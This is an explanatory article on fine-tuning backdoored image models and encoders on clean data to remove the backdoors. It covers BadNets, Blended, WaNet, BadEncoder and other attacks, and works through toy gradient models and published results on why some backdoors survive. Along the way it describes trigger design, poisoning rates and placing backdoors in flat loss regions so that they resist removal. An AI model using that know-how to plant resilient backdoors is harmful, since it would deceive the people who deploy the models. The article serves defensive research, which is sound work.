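# Removing backdoors from pretrained models by fine-tuning on clean data

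## What a backdoor is and what the defender has to work with

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a machine-learning model that produces an output chosen by an attacker when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The trigger might be a sticker in a photograph, a rare word in a sentence, or a slight distortion of a whole image. The model behaves normally on every input without the trigger, so ordinary testing does not expose the backdoor. One common defence is fine-tuning, which here means training the suspect model a little further on examples known to be clean, in the hope that the backdoor fades while the useful behaviour stays. This sometimes removes the backdoor completely and sometimes leaves it almost untouched.

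A neural network turns an input into an output using a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the right answers on a collection of examples. Nobody writes down the resulting rules, so an attacker who can alter the examples or the weights can add a rule that no one will find by reading code.

### A yellow square on a stop sign

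The standard example of a backdoor comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The researchers trained a network to classify American traffic signs as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. To its training data they added pictures of stop signs with a yellow square near the bottom, about the size of a Post-it note, and labelled those pictures as speed-limit signs. The trained network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unaltered signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network they had trained on clean data. They then stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified the photograph as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

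The yellow square is the trigger here, and "speed limit" is the target class, the label the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples the attacker altered. Experiments often set it at 10% (for example, Li, Li and colleagues, 2020, *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*), but an attack can need far less. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added 57 altered pictures to a face-recognition training set of about 600,000, a poisoning rate of roughly 0.01%. The system then identified people wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as a chosen person about 90% of the time.

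The attacker wants two things at once: correct answers on ordinary inputs, so that the owner accepts the model, and the chosen answer on triggered ones. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, put this compactly. Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ an input with true label $y$, $B$ the operation that puts the trigger into an input, and $c$ the rule that picks the attacker's label. The attacker wants

$$f(x) = y \quad\text{and}\quad f(B(x)) = c(y).$$

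If $c$ gives the same target class whatever the true label, the attack is "all-to-one". In an "all-to-all" attack the result depends on the true label; Gu and his co-authors made a digit reader that took each triggered digit for the next one up. As a training problem, with weights $\theta$ and loss $L$, the two wishes become a sum of two averages over the data, in the formulation of Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *PBP*, a study of malware detectors:

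$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[L(f_\theta(x), y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[L(f_\theta(B(x)), c(y))\big].$$

The left-hand term is the ordinary training loss, and the right-hand term is the backdoor loss. An attacker who poisons the data does not need to change the training program, because standard training on the mixed data lowers both terms.

### How a suspect model arrives

The most straightforward way for a backdoor to get into a model is through outsourced training. In this form of machine learning as a service (MLaaS), a customer sends data and a description of the network to a provider and gets weights back. Gu and colleagues describe a customer who tests the returned model on held-out examples and accepts it if its accuracy reaches an agreed figure. A dishonest provider can poison the data, change the training settings or write the weights by hand, as long as the model passes this test.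 The test is weak because a backdoor may barely affect accuracy on clean data. Across 90 backdoored digit classifiers, the error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of the honestly trained network.

A model may also come from a public repository. The user normally adapts it to a new task, usually by keeping the feature extractor (the layers that turn an input into a vector of numbers) and replacing the classifier head (the last layer, which turns the vector into a label). Some downloads are pretrained encoders, which are feature extractors with no head, trained on a huge unlabelled dataset and meant as a base for many different classifiers. *BadEncoder* (2021) showed that a backdoor in such an encoder passes simultaneously to several classifiers built on it. The demonstrations included OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs, and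 an image encoder from Google.

Models that their owners keep updating are also exposed through the outside data that each update brings in. Makers of malware detectors, for example, draw on public repositories to which anyone can submit a file, so an attacker can plant samples there without dealing with the maker. Nguyen and colleagues also describe how analysts repair such models after finding malicious files that the detector passed as safe. The analysts fine-tune on a small set of examples because full retraining takes too many resources.

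### What the defender has, and lacks

*Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual defender in this literature as someone who can read and change the model's weights, has clean data and has limited computing power. (A customer who only pays for a model's predictions may not have the weights, and can then do much less.) The clean set is the set of trusted examples that the defender uses for fine-tuning, and its size varies greatly between experiments. Nguyen and colleagues use as little as 1% of the training data, whereas Sha and colleagues assume that the user can get a clean version of the whole original training set when the user would otherwise deploy the model unchanged. Success with a full clean training set is weak evidence that fine-tuning will work for a defender who has a few hundred labelled images.

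What the defender lacks is the trigger, the target class and the poisoned examples. The rest of the training data is often out of reach too, because the vendor never supplied it or because retention or privacy rules have since closed off access to it. Nor is there normally a trusted copy of the same model to compare with. The consequence shows in the mathematics. Purification, meaning any change to a trained model's weights intended to remove a backdoor, would ideally solve the attacker's problem with one sign reversed:

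$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[L(f_\theta(x), y)\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(f_\theta(B(x)), c(y))\big],$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much weight removal gets against accuracy. A defender who knows neither $B$ nor $c$ cannot compute the right-hand term. Plain fine-tuning, which trains all the weights on the clean set with the ordinary loss, lowers the left-hand term only. Any damage to the backdoor is a side effect.

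That gives the defender little to work with, but there are good practical reasons to try fine-tuning. Anyone who downloads an encoder or a general classifier has to train it further for the new task anyway, so Sha and colleagues call the defence "zero-cost" in that setting. One pass over the new data took them about 0.004 GPU-hours (about 15 seconds) and cut the success rate of a BadEncoder attack from 99.8% to 12.7%. Where fine-tuning is an extra step, it is still much faster than training from scratch. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) fine-tuned AlexNet, an early image network, within an hour, and put training it from scratch at more than six days.

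Unlike many other defences, fine-tuning also doesn't require the defender to guess what the trigger looks like. Neural Cleanse, a well-known detection method, searches for the smallest patch that would make the model assign any image to a given class, and flags the model if one class needs an abnormally small patch. Li and colleagues point out that this search assumes a single trigger that works on every image, and several later attacks violate that assumption. Some triggers may still be harder to remove by fine-tuning than others.

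### The attacks that researchers test against

Seven attacks recur in the experiments, including BadNets, Blended and SSBA. BadNets, named after its paper, stamps one fixed patch on the image and changes the label. Blended, from Chen and colleagues, mixes a whole trigger picture $k$ faintly into the input $x$, giving $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$ with a small $\alpha$. Their triggers included a Hello Kitty cartoon and random noise. SSBA, the sample-specific attack of Li and colleagues, uses an encoder-decoder network to hide a short text string in each picture as invisible noise that differs from picture to picture.

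The label-consistent attack avoids wrong labels, the most obvious trace of poisoning. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, found that adding a trigger patch to correctly labelled pictures hardly works, because the network can recognise the object without the patch. They then distorted the poisoned pictures slightly, so that the object was hard for the network to recognise but the label still looked right to a person, and the network learned to rely on the patch.

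WaNet, an attack by Nguyen and Tran, warps the image slightly and smoothly instead of adding a pattern to it. They also train on images with other, random warps and correct labels, because without these the network learned pixel-level artefacts of the warping, which Neural Cleanse could detect. The Input-aware attack, from *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020), trains a generator to make a separate trigger for every input. A penalty keeps the triggers different, and training also requires that one image's trigger fail on another. BadEncoder changes an encoder so that the vectors of triggered images move towards the vector of one chosen target image, while the vectors of clean images stay where they were.

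These seven attacks are convenient benchmarks, and all of them target image models. A defence that beats them has been shown to work against published attacks, most of which were not designed with fine-tuning in mind.

### Keeping score

Two numbers describe a suspect model. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test inputs that the model labels correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs for which it gives the attacker's output. Measuring the ASR requires knowing the trigger. Researchers know it in their experiments, but the defender of a real model doesn't and has to find substitutes for the ASR.

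Even a complete purification need not bring the ASR to zero, because a model without any backdoor can still put some triggered inputs in the target class. How many depends partly on a detail of the definition. Turner and colleagues count only test inputs that do not already belong to the target class:

$$\text{ASR} = \Pr\big[f(B(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \,\big|\, y \neq y_{\text{target}}\big].$$

Other papers stamp the trigger on every test input. With ten equally common classes, a tenth of those inputs already belong to the target class, so a clean model that classifies them correctly gets an ASR near 10%. Under the stricter definition, which excludes the target class, a clean model's ASR comes only from its ordinary mistakes. A model with 94% accuracy whose errors fall evenly over the nine wrong classes would score about 0.7%. Sha and colleagues report figures from about 7% to 10% after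 their best defence on CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class image set. If they counted all test images, a clean model would score about the same, and the figures shouldn't be read as signs of a remaining backdoor. The same figures would mean that part of the backdoor survived if the target class was left out.

For attacks that aim for any wrong answer rather than a fixed target, Liu and colleagues measure success as one minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered inputs to accuracy on clean ones. This measure can be above zero even without a backdoor, because a sticker can hide part of a sign. Gu and colleagues' clean traffic-sign network fell from 90.0% accuracy to 82.0% on signs with the yellow square. The fair comparison is therefore always with a clean model on the same triggered inputs.

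To rank defences, researchers often fold the two numbers into one. The Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER), as Nguyen and colleagues give it, is

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta\text{ASR}) - \max(0, \Delta\text{Acc}) + 1}{2},$$

where $\Delta\text{ASR}$ is the fall in attack success and $\Delta\text{Acc}$ the fall in clean accuracy. Suppose that a defence takes the ASR from 100% to 5% and accuracy from 94% to 92%. The rating is $(0.95 - 0.02 + 1)/2 = 0.965$. Doing nothing scores 0.5, which makes mediocre ratings look better than they are, and wrecking the model so that it guesses among ten classes (ASR 10%, accuracy 10%) scores 0.53. The formula also depends on where the attack started: complete removal of a backdoor that worked 77% of the time earns at most 0.885. It is safer to read the rating next to the two figures from which it comes.

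### From BadNets to the first doubts

The BadNets paper tested whether a backdoor survives further training. Gu and colleagues adapted their backdoored American sign network to Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. They kept the convolutional layers, which extract features, and trained the three layers above them from scratch on clean Swedish pictures. The new network reached 74.9% accuracy on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. A network adapted from an American one without a backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. When the researchers multiplied the input weights of the neurons that responded to the trigger by 20 before handing the model over, accuracy on triggered signs dropped to 45.1%. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%, which a careful user might have noticed.

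This test put a new head on a frozen feature extractor, so the layers that recognised the yellow square never changed. The backdoor survived only as a general loss of accuracy, and the attacker could no longer choose which wrong answer the model gave. The result is therefore too narrow to prove that backdoors survive fine-tuning, though people sometimes cite it as proof.

Within months, Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017) proposed retraining as a deliberate defence. In *Neural Trojans*, they suggested that the buyer of a network continue training it on legitimate data so that it would stop responding to the trigger. Their networks classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a simple benchmark, and the trigger was the figure 4 in a printed computer font. Retraining on 12,000 clean samples cut the backdoor's success rate from 99.2% to 5.9% and lowered accuracy by about two points, as it also did in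 a network without a backdoor. That was a fifth of the original training set, far more data than many defenders have. With fewer than about 10,000 samples, the success rate stayed above 10%.

A year later the *Fine-Pruning* paper, which shares two authors with BadNets, tested the idea on harder tasks. Fine-tuning alone cut the success rate of a face-recognition backdoor from 100% to 0%, but the rate fell only from 77% to 43.5% on a speech recogniser and from 99.1% to 92.1% on traffic signs. Liu and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning alone is not a sufficient defence, and proposed first removing neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs and then fine-tuning. In 2022 Sha and colleagues claimed nearly the reverse in their title, based on experiments that changed all the weights and, for backdoors that persisted, used much larger learning rates (larger steps at each update).

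## Why training on clean data removes some backdoors and leaves others

Clean examples contain no trigger, so a model can reach the lowest possible loss on them with its backdoor intact. But when Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their three backdoored networks on clean data, one backdoor disappeared and another remained almost intact. A model small enough to work through by hand shows how the same procedure can do both.

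### A trigger with its own weight

The model below is an illustration and does not describe any real network. It sorts inputs into two classes by the sign of a score:

$$\text{score} = 2s + 6t.$$

Here $s$ is the content of the input, either $+1$ or $-1$, and $t$ is the trigger, 1 if present and 0 if absent. The attacker's target is the positive class. On clean inputs the score is $+2$ or $-2$, so the model classifies them all correctly. An input with negative content and a trigger scores $-2 + 6 = 4$, so the model puts it in the target class. The backdoor works as long as the trigger's weight exceeds the content's weight of 2.

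Suppose that the defender fine-tunes this model on clean data. If $w$ is the trigger's weight and $\ell$ the loss on one example, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = \ell'(\text{score})\cdot t,$$

and $t = 0$ in every clean example. The gradient on $w$ is exactly zero. A larger clean set, a higher learning rate or a longer run changes nothing.

The only part of an ordinary training recipe that still affects $w$ is weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0005, both common settings for image networks, each step multiplies $w$ by $1 - 0.00005$. While the clean loss holds the content's weight near 2, the trigger's weight falls from 6 to 2 after

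$$n \approx \frac{\ln 3}{0.00005} \approx 22{,}000 \text{ steps}.$$

A defender with 2,500 clean images in batches of 256 takes about ten steps per epoch (one pass over the clean set) and would need about 2,200 epochs. Researchers who test fine-tuning usually stop after 50 or 100 epochs.

Liu and colleagues made the same argument about real networks in 2018, after finding neurons that activate on triggered inputs but not on clean ones. Clean accuracy does not depend on the weights of these neurons, and gradient descent updates only neurons that at least one training input activates, so fine-tuning on clean data should leave them unchanged. But these neurons showed up clearly in the face recogniser, and fine-tuning removed that network's backdoor completely. Neurons in one layer that are inactive on clean inputs therefore can't fully explain why some backdoors survive.

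### Weights that clean and triggered inputs share

In a real network the signal from the trigger passes through many weights that also carry ordinary content. The toy model can represent this with one shared weight $v$:

$$\text{score} = v(as + bt), \qquad v = 1,\; a = 2,\; b = 6.$$

The scores are the same as before, and $b$ still gets no gradient from clean data, but $v$ now does. Any positive $v$ and $a$ with $va = 2$ produce the same scores on clean inputs, while the trigger contributes $6v$. The backdoor fails once $6v < 2$, or $v < 1/3$. Infinitely many backdoor-free models therefore fit the clean data perfectly, but their clean loss is no lower than the backdoored model's.

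Whether training ever reaches one of them depends on the path it takes. Consider gradient flow, the idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and let $g$ be the derivative of the clean loss with respect to the product $va$. Then

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = -g\,a, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = -g\,v,$$

where $t$ now stands for training time, and so

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(v^2 - a^2\right) = -2gva + 2gva = 0.$$

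Gradient flow on clean data keeps $v^2 - a^2$ constant. This difference is $-3$ at the starting point, and no other positive pair $(v, a)$ has the same difference and $va = 2$.

A defender could reset $v$ to 0.1, which lowers the clean score to 0.2 and gives training an error to correct. If both weights train until the clean score is 2 again, the conserved quantity is $0.01 - 4 = -3.99$, and solving $v^2 - 4/v^2 = -3.99$ gives $v \approx 0.91$. Nearly all of the change is in $v$, so training mostly reverses the reset. The trigger contributes about 5.5, and the backdoor survives. If the defender instead freezes $v$ at 0.1 and trains only $a$, $a$ has to rise to 20. The trigger then contributes only 0.6 against a content score of 2, and the backdoor is removed. The two repaired models give identical answers on every clean input.

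Removing the backdoor in this toy model depends on how far the shared weight ends up from its old value, which clean accuracy does not measure. The direction of the change also matters. In practice, gradient descent takes steps of finite size $\eta$, and each step multiplies $v^2 - a^2$ by $1 - \eta^2 g^2$. The two weights slowly approach each other, towards $v = a = \sqrt{2}$, where the trigger has a larger effect than it did at the start. The toy model is not a guide to choosing a learning rate, but it does explain why some defenders reset part of a real network before fine-tuning it. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey, covers a method that gives the classifier head new random weights.

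### Small loss, small updates

The toy model doesn't move from its starting point because its clean loss is already at the minimum. A well-trained classifier is close to that minimum too. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the derivative with respect to the score of the correct class is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to that class. The derivative is $-0.5$ at $p = 0.5$ but only $-0.001$ at $p = 0.999$, and the updates to the weights behind that score shrink in proportion. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Amnesia*, regard these small updates as the basic limit of fine-tuning as a defence, and their method first trains on random labels to create a large loss.

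In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 classifier with a Blended backdoor for 100 epochs on 5% of the clean training data, using the original training's learning rate. The attack success rate fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%. In the last convolutional layer, which has 512 neurons, the size of each neuron's weights hardly changed, and the gradients on the first batch were very small throughout. The neurons most involved in the backdoor, measured by how much their activation changes when the trigger appears, got no larger gradients than the rest.

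That is good evidence for one attack on one network. The same procedure on the same kind of network cut the success rate of a WaNet backdoor from 98.90% to 1.26% and that of a BadNets backdoor from 93.79% to 1.70%, although those models also fitted their clean data well. Small gradients, which explain why fine-tuning can fail, don't explain why it worked in these cases.

When fine-tuning on clean data removes a backdoor, the usual explanation is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier behaviour when a network trains on something new. New training changes the weights that stored the old behaviour, and without examples of that behaviour in the data, nothing restores it. Researchers in continual learning treat forgetting as a problem, but *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (Pham, Ta and colleagues, 2024) argues that fine-tuning defences work because of it.

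A small change in learning rate can greatly affect how much of a backdoor fine-tuning removes. Pham and colleagues fine-tuned a BadNets model for 50 epochs on 5% of GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. At a learning rate of 0.005, the attack success rate (ASR) was still 93.31%. At 0.01 it was 3.09%, with nearly the same clean accuracy (97.30% and 97.21%, respectively). The effect also depended on the architecture. At the higher learning rate, the ASR of a Blended backdoor on the same dataset fell to 1.86% in ResNet-18, a common image network, but only to 47.22% in the smaller ResNet-20.

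Moving the weights further also removes useful behaviour when the clean set is not enough to preserve everything the model had learned. On ImageNet-10, a ten-class set of photographs, the lower learning rate was enough to cut the attack success rate of BadNets from 99.36% to 6.71%, but clean accuracy fell from 89.65% to 73.27%.

### Leaving the region where the backdoor works

Researchers often picture training as movement over a landscape, where each setting of the weights is a location and the loss is its height. A backdoored model has two such landscapes, one for clean inputs and one for triggered inputs with the attacker's label. Plain fine-tuning follows the slope of only the clean one.

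Pham and colleagues compared the two by walking in a straight line from a backdoored model with weights $\theta_B$ to the fine-tuned version with weights $\theta_F$, testing the mixtures

$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_B + \alpha\,\theta_F, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

They did this for BadNets on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. Clean loss and clean accuracy stayed level throughout, while the loss on triggered images rose and the ASR fell to nearly zero. The weights had moved within a region of level clean loss to a part of it where the backdoor no longer works. This corresponds, in a real network, to moving along $va = 2$ until $v$ passes 1/3.

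The level line also casts some doubt on a common description of the failures. Zhu and colleagues wrote in their 2023 paper that fine-tuning cannot escape the local minimum in which the backdoored model sits, and *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* repeats the hypothesis. A local minimum suggests that the loss must rise before the model can leave it, but the clean loss stayed flat between these BadNets models and their fine-tuned versions, so the clean data provided no slope to follow. Larger steps and the randomness of small batches can still move a model across a flat region, which is probably why the learning rate made such a difference. Blended models may be different, since the line in these plots ends at a model that fine-tuning had cleaned.

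An older experiment supports the view that backdoor-free weights are not rare. *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) took two backdoored models and used a limited amount of clean data to train a curved path of weights between them. The two original models were highly vulnerable to attack, but models along the path combined high clean accuracy with low attack success, and did so better than models that were simply fine-tuned. A defender seldom has two versions of a suspect model, but the result suggests that the hard part is reaching backdoor-free weights.

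How far the weights move from the backdoored model matters even after the ASR is low. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) took models that five purification methods, all more elaborate than plain fine-tuning, had brought to a low ASR, and interpolated linearly between their weights and the original backdoored weights. For most of these models, the ASR rose above 20% by the time the backdoored weights made up about half of the mixture. They also fine-tuned models on correctly labelled images containing the real trigger, which only someone who knows the trigger can do. The ASR of those models stayed at 2% or less until the backdoored weights made up over 80% of the mixture. Min and colleagues conclude that ordinary purification stops too early, when the trigger no longer works but the weights are still close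 to those of a working backdoor.

Backdoors also survive fine-tuning better when the attacker has placed them in a flat region of the loss landscape, where moderate changes to the weights barely weaken them.

### Orthogonality and linearity

The distance the weights move during fine-tuning cannot be the only thing that determines whether a backdoor survives. In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18 on poisoned CIFAR-10 images for 10 epochs, which produced a classifier with 73% accuracy and a BadNets backdoor with a 100% attack success rate. They then trained it for 100 epochs on only clean images. Accuracy rose to 91%, but the attack success rate was still 100%. The gain in accuracy shows that the network had plenty of clean loss to reduce, so its weights must have changed a good deal.

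Their explanation starts from an approximation. Let $\theta_b$ be the weights after the network has learned the backdoor, $\theta_c$ the weights after the clean training that follows, and $x_b$ a triggered input. If the weights do not move too far, the output on the triggered input changes roughly in proportion to the movement:

$$f(x_b,\theta_c) \approx f(x_b,\theta_b) + \nabla_\theta f(x_b,\theta_b)^{\top}(\theta_c - \theta_b).$$

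The last term is zero when the movement is at right angles to the gradient for triggered inputs. Clean training then leaves the output on triggered inputs unchanged, however much the weights have moved in other directions. Zhang and colleagues call this property orthogonality. The theorem they derive from it adds little to the assumption, but they also prove a bound for the general case. Leaving out constants, the backdoor's loss after clean training is at most

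$$2r_b + C\,\lVert \tilde{Y}_c\rVert^2\,\lVert \Phi_c^{\top}\Phi_b\rVert^2,$$

where $r_b$ is its loss before, $\tilde{Y}_c$ collects the errors that the model still made on clean data, and $\Phi_c^{\top}\Phi_b$ measures the overlap between the gradients for clean and triggered inputs. The product brings the two explanations together. A backdoor is safe from clean training if the model has almost no clean error left, and it is also safe if the overlap is close to zero. The researchers go on to read a large overlap as a sign that the backdoor will fade, which an upper bound cannot establish. The approximation also holds only near the starting weights, so the argument says little about fine-tuning with large steps.

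To measure orthogonality, they compute the average gradient over a batch of clean inputs and over a batch of triggered ones, then take the angle between the two. They count about 70° as close to orthogonal in a deep network. They measure linearity in the part of the network that carries the backdoor, using the $R^2$ of a straight-line fit between small changes to that part's inputs and the resulting changes in its outputs. A score near 1 means the trigger acts like a simple switch.

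Simple patches score high on both angle and linearity, with BadNets at 78.79° and 0.99. The Composite attack, whose trigger is a combination of ordinary features that the classifier needs anyway, has the lowest scores, 42.95° and 0.68. Reflection, which blends a second picture into the image like a reflection in glass, has 61.03° and 0.88. Instagram and DFST, which use photographic filters as triggers, have angles of 62° to 64° and linearity around 0.8, and WaNet is close to them at 65.44° and 0.82. SIG, which overlays faint wave-like stripes, scores low only on linearity (0.77).

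Attacks with small angles tend to resist removal. Zhang and colleagues tested four removal methods on CIFAR-10, none of them plain fine-tuning. The best results still left an attack success rate of 52.35% for Composite and 27.02% for Reflection, while all four methods brought BadNets below 4%. Other attacks fit the pattern poorly. Lira, which uses a trained network to make invisible triggers, has a large angle of 72.78°, but one of the four methods left its success rate at 100%.

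At first sight these results contradict the theory, according to which orthogonal backdoors should be the durable ones. Part of the answer is that several of the removal methods look for neurons or features that serve only the backdoor, and an orthogonal backdoor is easier to separate out. The angles themselves supply another part. If $g_c$ and $g_b$ are the gradients of the clean loss and the backdoor loss, a small step of size $\eta$ on clean data changes the backdoor loss by about

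$$-\eta\,\lVert g_c\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert\cos\varphi,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between them. For any angle below 90° this is negative, so the step makes the backdoor slightly stronger. The cosine is 0.73 for Composite and 0.19 for BadNets. Clean training keeps a Composite backdoor in good repair because it keeps the features that the trigger consists of in good repair. Every attack that the researchers scored has an angle below 90°, so where clean training does destroy a backdoor, it does so through larger movements that this calculation doesn't capture.

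The table puts the angles and linearity scores next to the ASRs that Zhu and colleagues measured in 2023 after plain fine-tuning with 5% clean data, so that readers can check whether the scores predict those ASRs. Both groups used CIFAR-10 and similar networks.

| Attack | Angle | Linearity | ASR after plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 78.79° | 0.99 | 1.70% |
| TrojanNN (patch trigger) | 75.24° | 1.00 | 35.50% |
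| Blended | 72.63° | 1.00 | 82.22% |
| SIG | 72.16° | 0.77 | 5.74% |
| Input-aware | 70.72° | 0.99 | 65.85% |
| WaNet | 65.44° | 0.82 | 1.26% |

The angle does not predict which of these backdoors survive, since Blended and SIG are half a degree apart and have opposite outcomes. The two attacks with low linearity both disappeared, but so did BadNets, and six attacks are too few to support a conclusion. The groups also trained their own models, which can change the results greatly. Fine-pruning left SIG at 7.06% in one laboratory and 79.08% in the other, so even a defender who knew which attack was in the model could not predict the outcome from these results.

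The theory is more useful for showing what reliable forgetting would require. *Selective Amnesia* (Zhu and colleagues) cites earlier work in which networks forgot an old task when the new one had similar input features but different labels. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) likewise calls for training that overlaps with the backdoor task without affecting the clean task. Triggered images with correct labels fit that description. When Min and colleagues fine-tuned CIFAR-10 models on such images, the average attack success rate (ASR) across four attacks fell from 99.09% to 1.34%. Clean images also have correct labels, but they lack the trigger and so overlap less with the backdoor task.

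## Running plain fine-tuning: data, layers, learning rate and duration

Clean images act on a backdoor only indirectly, so the result depends heavily on how the defender sets up fine-tuning. The defender has to assemble a clean set, choose which layers to train, set the learning rate, decide when to stop, and measure the effect on clean accuracy. Sha and colleagues tested most of these choices in their 2022 paper, "Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks."

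The experiments covered three situations, all with a poisoning rate of 10%. In the encoder-based situation, a user builds a classifier on a downloaded encoder that carries a BadEncoder backdoor. In the transfer-based situation, the user replaces the head of a complete classifier and trains it for a new task. These classifiers were originally trained on CIFAR-100, and the new task was CIFAR-10 or German traffic signs. In the standalone situation, the user could deploy the model as it is and fine-tunes it only to remove a possible backdoor. The transfer-based and standalone tests used the BadNets, Blended, WaNet, Input-aware and LF attacks. LF's trigger is a low-frequency pattern spread over the whole image.

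Plain fine-tuning worked best when the model was adapted to a new task. The BadEncoder attack largely disappeared within one epoch. In the transfer tests on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate of BadNets fell from 94.5% to 37.8% after one epoch and 22.1% after 100. In the standalone tests, Blended still succeeded 97.8% of the time after 100 epochs, even though the model was fine-tuned on a clean copy of the entire training set. Much of the difference is probably due to smaller updates in the standalone tests. A model with a new head and a new task makes large errors on clean data at first, whereas a model that keeps its old task makes hardly any, so fine-tuning changes it less. In the standalone case, the claim in the paper's title therefore depends on a different learning-rate schedule, which Sha and colleagues call super-fine-tuning.

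### Assembling and vetting the clean set

A small number of triggered examples in the clean set can restore the backdoor. Sha and colleagues measured how fast this happens by continuing to train purified CIFAR-10 models on data containing the original trigger and target label. With 10% of the examples poisoned, the attack success rate for BadNets rose from 7.3% to 93.5% within two epochs, while a model that had never had a backdoor needed seven epochs to reach that level. With 1% poisoned, the purified models took three to six epochs to pass the 81.9% that the never-backdoored model reached after 15. With 0.1% poisoned, a model purified by super-fine-tuning was still at 2.3% after three epochs.

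These were deliberate attacks with the attacker's own training settings, so a defender who overlooks a few bad images would probably see the backdoor return more slowly. But 1% of a clean set of 2,500 images is only 25. Looking through the set will catch a yellow square but not the slight warping of WaNet or the invisible noise of SSBA, and checking the labels won't expose a label-consistent attack. The source of the examples is therefore better evidence that they are clean than their appearance. The safest examples are those the defender collected and labelled, or those from a source the attacker could not write to.

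A clean set can be a poor choice for fine-tuning even if it contains no triggered images. In *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) kept the clean set at 5% of the training data's size and varied its origin. "Seen" images came from the training data itself, with perfect knowledge of which ones were clean. "Reserved" images came from the same source, but the model had never trained on them. The others were images with altered brightness, synthetic images from generative models, and external images from ImageNet, shrunk to CIFAR-10 size. The table gives their results for plain fine-tuning of a CIFAR-10 model with a BadNets backdoor.

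| Clean set | Clean accuracy after tuning | ASR after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved | 88.72% | 1.90% |
| Altered brightness | 88.23% | 1.57% |
| Synthetic | 86.19% | 3.23% |
| External | 76.42% | 1.67% |

All four sets removed this easy backdoor, but the external set lowered accuracy by 12 points more than the reserved one. A defender can therefore detect an unsuitable set by the drop in accuracy on ordinary inputs, as long as those inputs come from the model's real task and are not more images like those in the unsuitable set.

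Images the model had seen in training preserved accuracy best but were not the best for removing backdoors. Plain fine-tuning on them failed against the Blended attack, while unseen data lowered the attack success rate. Wei and colleagues think unfamiliar data moves the weights further from the backdoored starting point, which fits the argument about small gradients. However, where seen data already worked well, unseen data sometimes made the results more erratic. Reserved data from the same distribution looks like the best compromise, also because an attacker who poisoned the training set may never have touched it.

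A defender who has only external images can adapt them first. Wei and colleagues add to each image $x$ a small correction $\epsilon$ that makes the suspect model more confident of the right label $y$:

$$\min_{\epsilon}\; L\big(f(x+\epsilon),\, y\big) \quad\text{with}\quad \lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty \le 0.1.$$

The constraint limits how much any one pixel can change. With this step, accuracy after plain fine-tuning on external images rose from 76.42% to 85.06%, and the attack success rate stayed low, at 1.14%. However, the method reduces the same clean loss that drives fine-tuning, and attack success rose in some of the researchers' other tests. It also can't make up for a very poor match. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, a stronger form of fine-tuning on synthetic images left a BadNets model with 15.39% accuracy. The correction raised that to 39.62%, compared with about 58% from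 ordinary training of the same kind of network.

The match also matters for models with several tasks. In *Context is the Key*, Abad, Picek and colleagues (2024) put backdoors into vision transformers that perform whatever image task an example pair demonstrates, such as removing rain from a photograph. They measured the damage as the fall in similarity between the model's output and the correct image. A backdoor on rain removal caused a fall of about 52%. Five epochs of fine-tuning on 1% or 10% of the rain data barely changed the fall, while using all of the rain data reduced it to 16.47%. Using all the data from a different task only reduced it to 43.53%. Because a defender doesn't know which task the attacker chose, Abad and colleagues recommend fine-tuning on the widest possible combination of datasets.

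### Picking clean examples out of suspect data

Sometimes the only data available is the training set that may have carried the poison. Xu, Gu and Sakurai (2024), in *PAD-FT*, select the examples that the suspect model fits best. They score each image with a symmetric version of cross-entropy,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[H(y,p) + H(p,y)\big],$$

where $H$ is the cross-entropy, $y$ the given label and $p$ the model's predicted probabilities, and keep the lowest-scoring images of each class. On CIFAR-10 they kept 250 per class. They then use these images to set an upper limit on the output of each neuron, low enough to cut off the unusually strong activations that triggers tend to cause. Finally they fine-tune only the classifier head.

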